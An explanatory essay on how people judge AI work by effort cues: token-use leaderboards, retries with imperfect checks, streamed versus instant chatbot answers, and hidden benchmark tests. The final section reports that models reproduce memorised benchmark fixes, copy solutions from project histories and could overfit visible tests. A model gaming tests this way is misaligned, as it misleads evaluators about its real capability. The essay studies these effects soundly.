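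Dividing tokens by commits doesn't fix this, although some analytics companies sell a version of that ratio as a measure of return on investment. A week with twice the commits uses only 1.2 times the tokens, so tokens per commit fall by 40%, and an engineer looks more efficient in a busy week without having changed how they use the agent. The ratio is also unstable for the engineers a manager would be most likely to question. Of the 34 engineers with the highest tokens per commit in some weeks, only 17 were still in that group in the other weeks.

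The study's main limit is that commits are a poor measure of what an engineer achieves. They don't measure quality, and one commit may correct a typo while another finishes a month's work. Reviewing a colleague's code or designing a feature may produce no commits at all. This noise makes any real link between spending and output look weaker. When Agarwal and colleagues used the number of lines changed to correct for some of it, a week with twice the commits went with about 40% more tokens instead of 20%, which is a much stronger link but still far from proportional.

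Many of the tokens also went to work other than writing code. In a company survey about the two coding agents, respondents in technical jobs had used the agent for coding in 63% of their evaluations and for at least one other activity in 89%. The other activities were data analysis, brainstorming, research and planning. Respondents who had used an agent only for coding reported saving a median of 3 hours that week, compared with 10 hours for those with two or more other uses. Self-reported savings are weak evidence, but they are some reason not to assume that tokens without commits were wasted.

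Some of the tokens were surely wasted. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to about two-fifths of them didn't vary with the week's commits. When respondents were asked what had lost them time, about half of those who gave a usable answer mentioned wrong or low-quality output from the agent. A prototype that settles a design question can use as many tokens as an afternoon of bad answers, and the company's records didn't show which tokens went to which.

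A manager can't use the figure of 10% more commits to predict what a spending target would achieve, because JetBrains had set no target. Its engineers chose how much to use the agents, and presumably used them more when they had a reason to. Engineers under pressure to reach a target would have to find extra uses, which would probably be worth less than the ones they had already chosen. JetBrains also builds AI tools, so some of the heavy use may have been employees testing the company's own products.

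### Companies that ranked staff by tokens

Several companies rewarded token use anyway. In January 2026 Meta introduced a performance review system that would reward output over effort (Angelo, 2026, *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort*). By April, one of its employees had built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by token use (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). It awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used around 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user used 281 billion (People Matters, *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down*).

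That averages about 108,000 tokens a second over a month. No one could have read more than a tiny fraction of it, and most of it was probably agents re-sending their own histories. Meta closed the leaderboard within days, but it said this was because people had shared the data outside the company. By September, Gizmodo was citing reports that Meta had told engineers token counts would no longer be part of their evaluations.

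Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked their token use on internal leaderboards. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, some employees used an internal agent tool called MeshClaw just to raise their numbers. Fortune (2026) likewise describes staff running the company's AI on trivial tasks. Amazon said the numbers didn't affect performance reviews, but one employee said managers looked at them anyway.

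These accounts come from a few anonymous employees, so nobody knows how common the gaming was. Some gaming was likely, because the employer pays for the tokens. Engineers of any ability can leave an agent running overnight on a pointless task without paying for it, so a high token count doesn't separate strong engineers from weak ones the way education does in Spence's model.

Amazon shut its leaderboard, KiroRank, on May 29. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell asked staff not to use AI just for the sake of it, HR Brew reports. According to the Miami Herald, the company replaced the ranking with "normalized deployments", which tracks AI-assisted code that ships. This is a better measure because code has to pass whatever checks come before release. But it leaves out the planning and research that JetBrains employees reported, and engineers could raise it by shipping many small changes.

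Other companies began limiting their spending on AI. Agarwal and colleagues report that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and that its chief operating officer said there was not yet a link between token use and finished features. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Uber, Meta and AT&T were capping their staff's AI use.

A company that caps token spending can repeat the mistake behind the leaderboard in the opposite direction, by assuming that high spending is waste without looking at the work. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, so a cap would mainly affect them. Yet an estimated 36% of their spending was unrelated to their commits, compared with just over half for everyone else. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using token spend at most to keep track of resources. They suggest that companies record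 which task each agent session was for, so that a manager can compare what two engineers spent on similar work and check how the work turned out.

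## Retries and choosing one attempt from many

When a person says they tried fifty times, they usually mean that they learned from their failures and cared enough to keep going, but an AI agent can make fifty attempts without doing either. In the simplest kind of retry, the agent starts again with no memory of its earlier attempts, so its fiftieth attempt is no better on average than its first. Fifty attempts are more likely than one to include a good answer, but somebody still has to find it.

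Agents can also use the error messages from one attempt to write the next, which is closer to how people practice. A rater who sees only "50 attempts" can't tell whether each attempt built on the one before.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt has a chance p of being correct, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

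1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If an agent answers correctly 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The formula gives too high a success rate when p is an average over problems of different difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average problem from the MATH test 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to fail on the same problems.

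### A check that passes some wrong answers

An agent with fifty attempts needs a way to choose one. It might check each attempt, for example with software tests or a second model acting as judge, and submit the first that passes.

Suppose the check passes every correct attempt but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts at p = 5%, all 50 correct ones pass, and so do 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 50 of the 145 that pass, or 34%, are correct. The first attempt to pass is effectively a random draw from this group.

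| Attempts allowed | At least one is correct | At least one passes the check | The agent submits a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 54% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 79% | 27% |
| 20 | 64% | 96% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 99.96% | 34% |

Allowing a few retries helps because a single attempt usually fails the check, leaving the agent with nothing to submit. After about twenty attempts, more retries add almost nothing. An attempt that passes has a 34% chance of being correct, no matter how many tries the agent was allowed.

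Iyengar gives the general formula. If a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then the chance of submitting a correct answer after N attempts is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The chance that retrying ends in a correct result can never exceed a/s, which is 5/14.5, or about 34%, in the example. A check that passed only 1% of wrong attempts would raise this limit to 84%. Doubling the agent's success rate to 10% while keeping the old check would raise it only to 53%. So the benefit of retries is limited by how accurately the check separates right attempts from wrong ones.

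A check can also hurt results by rejecting good work, especially when there is no second attempt. Iyengar analyzed data from a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, where a single attempt fixed the bug 32.5% of the time. Discarding attempts that a model judged more likely wrong than right lowered that rate to 25.1%.

### Experiments with repeated attempts

Much of the current work on retries builds on a 2024 paper by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues. *Large Language Monkeys* let models make up to 10,000 attempts per problem and separated coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, from the ability to pick out the correct attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the SWE-bench software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five DeepSeek attempts per bug also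 fixed more bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o, at less than a third of the cost.

The 56% figure relied on each project's own tests to identify a working fix. The MATH problems have no such tests. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each problem instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the share for which the best available selection method chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, so it still chose a wrong answer for more than half the problems.

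Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when software tests are incomplete. They took programs that had passed a benchmark's original tests and ran a much more thorough set on them. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

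Weaker models produced more of these false passes. For many of them, a program that had passed the original tests was less likely to be right than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match it. Stroebl and colleagues also found that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested at that ratio, even with free computation. In the invented example, the best number is zero once a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

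Iyengar reports that only 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of wrong programs by GPT-4o. This result and the earlier finding about weak models can both hold, because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while the earlier finding concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. Then about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though each is harder to catch.

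Using a language model as the check doesn't remove the problem. Iyengar examined about 11,000 wrong answers by Llama-3.1-70B to competition mathematics problems and found that a third of them fooled at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one made almost no difference on these problems, although it added as much as 4.8 percentage points on graduate-level science questions. Asking the same judge again is even less useful, as *FUSE* (2026) shows that averaging one judge's repeated verdicts mostly removes their randomness but leaves the judge's systematic errors in place.

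A better check can pick out a right answer much more often from the same set of attempts. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares ways of choosing among 32 attempts at Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. When those included both right and wrong attempts, picking the most common answer was wrong 24.7% of the time, while a trained selector was wrong 3.1% of the time.

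### Open mathematics problems

Retries are most useful where a check almost never passes a wrong answer, as with formal proofs in mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI systems on 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify step by step. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures for their interest and difficulty.

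The researchers designed the check to be hard to cheat. A program called Comparator confirms that the submission proves exactly the intended statement and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms, then reruns the whole proof through Lean's core. Comparator runs in a separate environment that the agent can't alter. Lean can't determine whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, a limit SiliconANGLE (2026) points out about other AI proofs. Fifty of the 68 statements came from an existing public library, and Bloom reviewed the other 18.

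Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets or a different setup. The table covers the conjectures for which the paper reports repeated attempts, and it includes the original attempts.

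| Conjecture | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra solved five conjectures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This is good evidence that more machine effort can produce better results. Conjecture 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. But the returns diminished quickly. The first two solutions cost about $10,000 each, including failed attempts, and the next three cost about $67,000 each.

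These results are better evidence that longer attempts help than that more attempts do. Every successful attempt on the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the original limit. One of them, a $405 solution to conjecture 1, came from the original run. Astra's prices weren't public yet, so Epoch AI had metered its spending at another model's lower prices, and it later disqualified the solution.

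The table also shows that an average success rate can be misleading. Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7%. If every conjecture had been equally hard, Astra would have solved about 12 of the 61 with three attempts at each. It solved 5, and 10 of its 14 successes were on the same two conjectures.

A model may be able to solve a conjecture even if its first few attempts fail. A model with a 20% chance per attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by someone by October 29, 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs from OpenAI.

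### What the chosen attempt leaves out

A Lean proof found after two hundred failures is still correct, so a rater who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the failed attempts. But a rater who wants to predict how the model will do on the next problem needs to count them. For example, Conjectures 74 and 571 each have a valid solution, but Astra solved one every time and the other only once in three attempts.

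Announcements of AI results in mathematics often omit this information. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, complained in a 2026 lecture that "Successes are announced and failures are not." When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra in August, one of its researchers acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that in January 2026, a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems put the success rate at only one to two percent.

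Google DeepMind did report how many Erdős problems its AlphaProof Nexus system attempted. The system solved 9 of 353, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. But Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine were formal statements drawn from seven problems, and that the system had unambiguously resolved only four of those problems.

When a check is imperfect, the number of discarded attempts is also evidence about whether the chosen answer is correct. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. The check again passes every correct attempt and 10% of wrong ones. If the first attempt passes, it is correct 77% of the time. If the first pass comes on the fifth attempt, that falls to 29%, and on the tenth, to 10%. The check's error rates stay the same, but a task that takes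 ten attempts to produce a pass is almost certainly hard. Because more attempts suggest a harder task, a rater who counted the agent's persistence in the answer's favor would be making a mistake.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in models' answers to mathematics problems. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get an answer that passed an automatic check, then had human experts review a sample of the passing answers. The experts judged 28% of these answers wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models reviewing the same kind of answers also found more errors for problems that took more attempts, but one found about half as many errors as the experts and the other about a quarter.

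The rule for choosing an attempt matters as much as the number of attempts. In Iyengar's data, submitting the answer with the highest combined score from several automatic checks gave 86% to 93% accuracy on competition mathematics, compared with roughly 81% from using model judges. On graduate-level science questions, the same rule gave about 43%, worse than a single call to one judge.

A producer can also choose the attempt that suits them best. Suppose a supplier has an agent write reports on its own accounts. A sound supplier always gets a clean report, and a supplier with a hidden unpaid loan gets one only when the agent misses the loan, which happens 5% of the time. If half of all suppliers have such a loan and each orders one report, a clean report raises the chance that the supplier is sound from 50% to 95%. But if a supplier with a hidden loan orders fifty reports, it has a 92% chance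 of getting at least one clean one to show, by the same formula that gives an agent's chance of finding a correct answer over repeated attempts. If the rater knows that suppliers do this, a clean report raises the chance only to 52%.

Producers should therefore report how many attempts they made, including the discarded ones, and how they chose among them. Knowing how often the check passes wrong answers also helps. If a check passes 1% of bad candidates and fifty bad candidates go through it independently, there is about a 40% chance that it passes at least one. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that repeatedly select improved versions of themselves. It counts every selection decision toward the overall risk of error, even those that ended in rejection, and recommends keeping the feedback used for selection separate from the final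 evaluation.

A rater usually can't verify a reported number of attempts, because a producer can make more without mentioning them. Setting the problems and the number of attempts in advance, as Epoch AI did for its benchmark run, makes failures much harder to hide. For the supplier report, the simplest safeguard is for the rater to run the agent and keep every report it writes.

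## The same chatbot answer, written out on screen or shown at once

Kruger and his colleagues told people different numbers of hours for how long the same poem took to write, to see whether reported effort alone changed their ratings. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a website or chatbot, because its operator can show more or less of the work without changing the result.

### The labor illusion

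In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) built a copy of a popular travel website and asked 266 people to search for the same trip. Everyone got the same list of flights and prices, some instantly and others after a wait of between 10 and 60 seconds. During the wait, some saw only a progress bar. The rest also saw a changing list of the airline and fare sites the service was searching, along with the fares it was finding.

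Participants then rated the value of the service by answering four questions on a seven-point scale, including whether it was of high quality and how much they would pay for it. People who had watched the search gave it an average of 5.36, compared with 4.96 from people who had seen only the progress bar. The display raised ratings at every waiting time, but ratings tended to fall as the wait got longer.

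In a second experiment, 118 people used two rival sites that returned the same flights, one instantly and one after a wait, and then chose which they preferred.

| Wait at the slower site | Chose it when it displayed the search | Chose it when it displayed only a progress bar |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

Most people preferred to wait a minute for results they could have had at once, if they could watch the search. Buell and Norton call this the labor illusion, because the appearance of work is enough to make a service seem more valuable.

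They also tested whether the amount of work mattered by telling 116 people that the site was searching either 3 fare sites or 36. The larger number didn't significantly raise ratings, but the amount may still matter. The display made a clear difference among people who were told 36, but only a small one, well within chance, among those who were told 3. An experiment of this size could easily miss a real effect of the amount.

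In another experiment, some participants read a list of about 100 sites and then waited 30 seconds without seeing the search. On average, they guessed that the service had searched 53 sites, while those who watched the search guessed 28. The people who watched still rated the service higher, so they weren't simply rewarding a search they thought was more thorough. Buell and Norton argue that people feel grateful when they watch someone work for them, and return the favor with a better rating. Gratitude is a reasonable basis for liking a service, but not for judging whether the figures in a supplier report are right.

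The display lowered ratings when the result was visibly bad. On a simulated dating site, people who watched a 15-second search and then got a match with an unattractive photo rated the service at 2.47, compared with 3.24 when the same kind of match appeared instantly. An unattractive photo is easy to recognize, but someone who can't tell that a report is wrong won't have this reason to mark it down.

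### A random draw in a French chatbot arena

The French Ministry of Culture runs compar:IA, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can then vote for one answer or rate them equal, and the site reveals the models' names only afterward. Sites like this are called arenas, and their votes are used to rank models.

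A chatbot normally streams its answer, showing the text on screen as the model writes it. In March 2026, compar:IA began storing some answers to save money. When a visitor entered an opening prompt that the same model had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to request a fresh answer from the model or replay a stored one.

The site's developers meant replays to look like streaming, with text arriving in small pieces separated by short pauses. But a server bug shortened the pauses. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer to the same set of prompts. Visitors therefore saw some answers appear gradually and others almost at once.

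Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used this random draw as an experiment. They checked that the draw was unrelated to who was asking, and that fresh and replayed answers to the same prompt were very similar in length. How an answer was displayed therefore had zero validity as a cue to its quality, and a voter who judged only the text would have ignored it.

In 474 votes that picked a winner between a fresh answer written out on screen and a replay shown at once, the replay won 22% of the time. Chen and colleagues' main estimate compares answers to the same prompt, using 1,005 votes that weren't ties. Being replayed lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 34. An answer that would otherwise have had an even chance of winning had about a one in four chance if it appeared at once.

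The arena's designers had the opposite worry, that faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable and so win votes they didn't deserve.

Every stored answer had first streamed to an earlier visitor, so Chen and colleagues could also compare the same text under both kinds of delivery. The 265 texts that received decisive votes both ways won 57% of their decisive votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared at once. (The figures don't add up to 100% because the texts were competing against other answers.) A text always streamed before anyone saw a replay of it, so this comparison isn't random in the way the draw was. But it does rule out worse writing as the reason the replays lost.

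Voters could also attach labels to their choice, such as "complete" or "superficial". When the same text appeared all at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The way text is displayed can't change whether it is correct. Correctness could differ between visitors if the answer depended on the date, but leaving out time-sensitive prompts hardly changed the main estimate.

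Labels were optional and people chose them along with their vote, so they may have been justifying a preference they already had. The labels therefore don't prove that voters believed the replayed answers contained mistakes. But anyone who read this feedback would think it was about the content, so asking raters to explain their choices wouldn't have exposed the problem.

Part of the penalty came from the contrast between the two answers on screen. When both sides streamed, visitors gave a thumbs-up to 5.6% of individual answers. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay next to a streaming answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay next to another replay, so people liked replays less even when nothing was streaming beside them. Contrast may also explain why ties became rarer when only one side was a replay. Some visitors who would have called the answers equal seem to have voted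 against the one that appeared all at once.

The site could replay an answer only if someone else had recently entered the same prompt, so many of the prompts behind these results were short and common, such as asking for the capital of France. The ten most frequent prompts account for 62% of the answers that could have been replays. The effect might be larger or smaller for the long, individual questions that people ask at work.

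### Credit for effort or easier reading

One explanation for the penalty is the effort heuristic: an answer that appears instantly looks as if it took no work. Another is that text is easier to follow when it arrives at a readable pace. A reader shown a full block of text may skim it, miss some of what it covers and think it incomplete. The replays changed both how much work the answer seemed to take and how easy it was to read, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

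The penalty was about 19 points for answers under 300 characters, 34 for medium ones and 48 for those over 1,500. This apparent rise with length could be chance, and it fits both explanations, since long blocks of text are harder to read and streaming a long answer gives people more work to watch. A clear penalty for short answers would favor the effort explanation, because one or two lines are easy to read without streaming, but that estimate is too imprecise to show one, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

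Chen and colleagues propose a way to test whether streaming impresses readers because it suggests effort or because it makes the answer easier to read. Researchers would show everyone the same answer on the same schedule, but tell half the readers that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If those readers are less impressed, the others must have been giving credit for effort. If both groups are equally impressed, easier reading is the better explanation.

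A second study by Chen and colleagues tested whether taking longer helps an answer that is already streaming. Slow answers often differ from fast ones in other ways, since harder questions and longer texts take more time. The researchers therefore used delays caused by congestion. If a model's answers to other visitors were unusually slow on a given day, its provider was probably busy, so an answer would arrive late for reasons unrelated to its content.

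The study covered 324,029 conversations, of which 80,205 ended in a decisive vote. Answers that streamed more slowly were not detectably more likely to win. According to the congestion estimate, doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 points, a range that includes a modest loss but excludes a large gain. By comparison, an answer with twice as much text won about 10 points more often, although longer answers may sometimes have deserved to win.

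Waiting did affect visitors' behavior outside the vote. When the first answers took twice as long, visitors were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23%. Most of that drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In about 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations, Chen and colleagues also found that slower replies made people less likely to continue.

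This agrees with the travel site results, where watching the search raised ratings at every waiting time but a longer search did not. In both settings, people seem to have responded to seeing the work, or at least to seeing the text arrive, without giving higher ratings because it took longer.

### A pause before the first word

An experiment on the delay before an answer begins did find a benefit from slowness. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in the United States complete three writing tasks with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Some people created new material, such as a slogan, and others gave advice, such as improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of changing careers. The researchers delayed the first word of every answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and then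 streamed the text at the same speed for everyone.

People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful (5.76 on a seven-point scale) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated them less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44). Ratings after 20 seconds were no better than after 9. The participants didn't all read the same text, because the model wrote a new answer to each request, but every group used the same model.

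These differences are much smaller than the penalty for replays, and the evidence for them is weaker. Tan and colleagues compared seven ratings, including clarity and trustworthiness, and the delay affected only two, thoughtfulness and usefulness. After a simple correction for testing seven ratings, the result for thoughtfulness is borderline and the result for usefulness is no longer significant. The delay also didn't change how often people sent prompts or copied the answers.

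Still, some participants read the pause as effort. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, which was more common among people with the longest waits. The interface showed only a pulsing cursor during the pause, so people had to supply their own explanation. The text streamed at the same speed in all three groups, so an easier reading pace can't explain this result.

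The way compar:IA displays answers may explain why the pause helped in this experiment but not in the arena. The site shows neither answer until both models have started writing, so a visitor who waited nine seconds for the first word couldn't tell which model had caused the wait and had no reason to credit either one with thinking harder. The congestion study also measured the whole time to the last word, typically about 20 seconds, whereas Tan and colleagues changed only the pause at the start.

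Tan told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that designers might be tempted to slow a model down to make it seem more powerful than it is. The experiment suggests that this might work a little, at least on people who aren't in a hurry. But a company that tried it on compar:IA's visitors could expect fewer follow-up questions and no clear gain in votes.

### When slowness looks like a fault

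People sometimes trust a machine less because it is slow. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. In the first, people imagined working as university admissions officers and received predictions of how well students would do. Some were told the predictions came from a colleague, others from an algorithm called StatCast. Each prediction was described as arriving either quickly (e.g. "immediately") or slowly (e.g. "after a long pause"). The second study used the same design for sales forecasts.

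In both studies, participants judged a colleague's slow predictions to be more accurate than quick ones, and an algorithm's slow predictions to be less accurate. The effects for the algorithm were small. In another study, which used sports predictions and gave participants an incentive to do well, they were more willing to rely on an algorithm's quick predictions than on its slow ones.

Efendić and colleagues attribute the difference to people's beliefs about the task. Participants thought that slowness meant more effort whether the predictor was a person or an algorithm, but they considered prediction hard for people and easy for algorithms. Effort improves a rater's opinion when the task seems to need it, so it improved participants' opinion of the person but not of the algorithm.

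The same beliefs could reconcile these results with the benefit that Tan and colleagues found. Forecasting sales sounds like a calculation, so a nine-second pause may look like a sign that the computer is having trouble. Advising a friend about a career sounds like it calls for thought, even from a machine, and there the pause may look like care. This explanation fits Cho and Schwarz's finding that people build the heuristic from whichever belief is on their mind. If it is right, the value of a pause will change as people's ideas about machines change, and users who get used to instant advice may start to see a nine-second wait as a fault too.

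No experiment described here varied both the delay and how hard people thought the task was for a machine, so this reconciliation is only a hypothesis. It also doesn't easily explain the compar:IA result. People presumably think naming the capital of France is easy for a chatbot, so an instant answer should have done at least as well as a streamed one. But in the forecasting studies people only read about how long a prediction had taken, while visitors to compar:IA watched text appear. Watching may matter more than beliefs about how long an answer took, or the streamed answers may have been easier to read.

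Distrusting a slow algorithm is reasonable in principle, because a long wait may mean the problem was difficult. A rater who worries about an unusually long reasoning trace relies on the same link. But waiting time is a worse cue to difficulty than trace length, because it also depends on how busy the provider's computers are. A user who waits a minute for a supplier report can't tell whether the accounts were hard to analyze or the provider was serving too many customers.

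### Consequences for preference votes

If a leaderboard based on blind votes doesn't control how answers appear, its rankings partly reflect how the site delivers the answers as well as what the models write. Suppose two models write equally well, but 10% of the first model's answers appear at once while all of the second's stream. If appearing at once lowers an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, the first model wins about 47.4% of decisive votes. With 10,000 votes, chance would move that figure by only about a point either way, so the leaderboard would show a statistically clear lead for the second model even though its writing is no better.

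Delivery can distort the ranking only if models have different shares of replays. Visitors could choose which models to compare, and compar:IA could replay an answer only when the same model had answered the same prompt within the previous few days. Models that visitors chose often were therefore probably more exposed to the penalty.

Developers can also use votes like these to train models. Suppose voters pick the better of two answers 70% of the time when both stream. The same penalty lowers that to about 44%, worse than chance, if only the better answer appears at once, and raises it to about 96% if only the worse one does. If replays are equally common among good and bad answers, these errors cancel over many votes, and the developer mainly needs more data. If they are more common among one model's answers, training on the text and the votes could teach a new model to avoid that model's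 style, even though nobody disliked the style itself.

The operator decides how the text appears on the screen, so a model can't exploit the penalty for replays by writing differently, as it can with voters' preference for longer answers. This makes the problem easier to fix. An arena can show all its answers the same way, or record how each one appeared and adjust the votes, as some arenas already do for length.

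If a leaderboard is meant to measure the whole service that people experience, its operator has a reason to count delivery. The operator should then also count the harm done by waiting, which votes between two answers measure poorly. When both answers are slow, one of them still wins, and the vote doesn't record that the visitor gave up on asking a second question. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting, alongside the votes, how often people continue the conversation.

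They also suggest testing whether replaying stored answers at a readable pace removes the penalty. This would make comparisons in an arena fairer, but users of an everyday chatbot would be waiting for text that was already complete. The wait may be worth it if the slower pace helps them understand the answer. If it only makes the answer seem more carefully written, the operator is using the labor illusion on its customers.

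## Judging the work itself: tests, spot checks and agreement

Producers can create most effort cues without improving the work, so a replacement cue must stay harder to produce for bad work than for good, even when producers know that raters use it. Tailored proposals seemed to meet this standard until the AI Bid Writer arrived. A cue is safest when doing the work well is the easiest way to produce it.

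### Tests the producer hasn't seen

A hidden test is a check that the producer didn't write and can't read. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software bugs, each bug comes with two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once an agent fixes the bug. The other already passes and should still pass after the fix, so it catches changes that break something else. The agent sees only the code and a description of the bug, and its fix counts only if every test passes.

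An agent that can read the tests could write code that gives the right output only for the few inputs they use. If the tests are hidden, its best way to pass them is to fix the bug. Running the tests takes the rater almost no effort and no knowledge of programming; most of the effort goes into writing tests that deserve trust.

Checking tests can take a lot of work. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate bugs. The company later audited 138 bugs in the benchmark that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the audited bugs still had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. That is about 82 bugs, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

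Most of these flaws made good work fail. For one bug in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that doesn't use it fails. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes one of three problems that the original programmers fixed together, but the tests cover all three.

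The audit also found that the fixes can appear in models' training data, because the bugs come from public projects. Given a short hint about one bug in Django, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact original fix. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the fix or specific details of the description for at least some tasks. A model that remembers the fix will pass a hidden test even if it can't fix a similar bug.

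OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. A separate audit by one person, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% are unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

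Some of the broken tasks have tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers picked this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's automated review. Pass rates had reached 80.3% by then. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

Even a sound test covers only part of what makes work good. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 fixes written by AI. Maintainers are the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, and these four weren't told whether a person or a model had written each fix. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI fixes that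 passed the tests. Some of these were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a set of human fixes that the projects had accepted in the past. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so the "roughly half" isn't just a result of strict reviewing. But the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as human contributors can, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

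Hidden tests therefore meet the standard only for the behavior they check, and only while the producer can't get the answers. A producer who expects such tests has no reason to make the code readable. Raters of written work can use the same method by asking questions whose answers they already know. For example, a rater who has a bank's letter confirming the supplier's loan balance can withhold it and check whether the report gives the correct figure.

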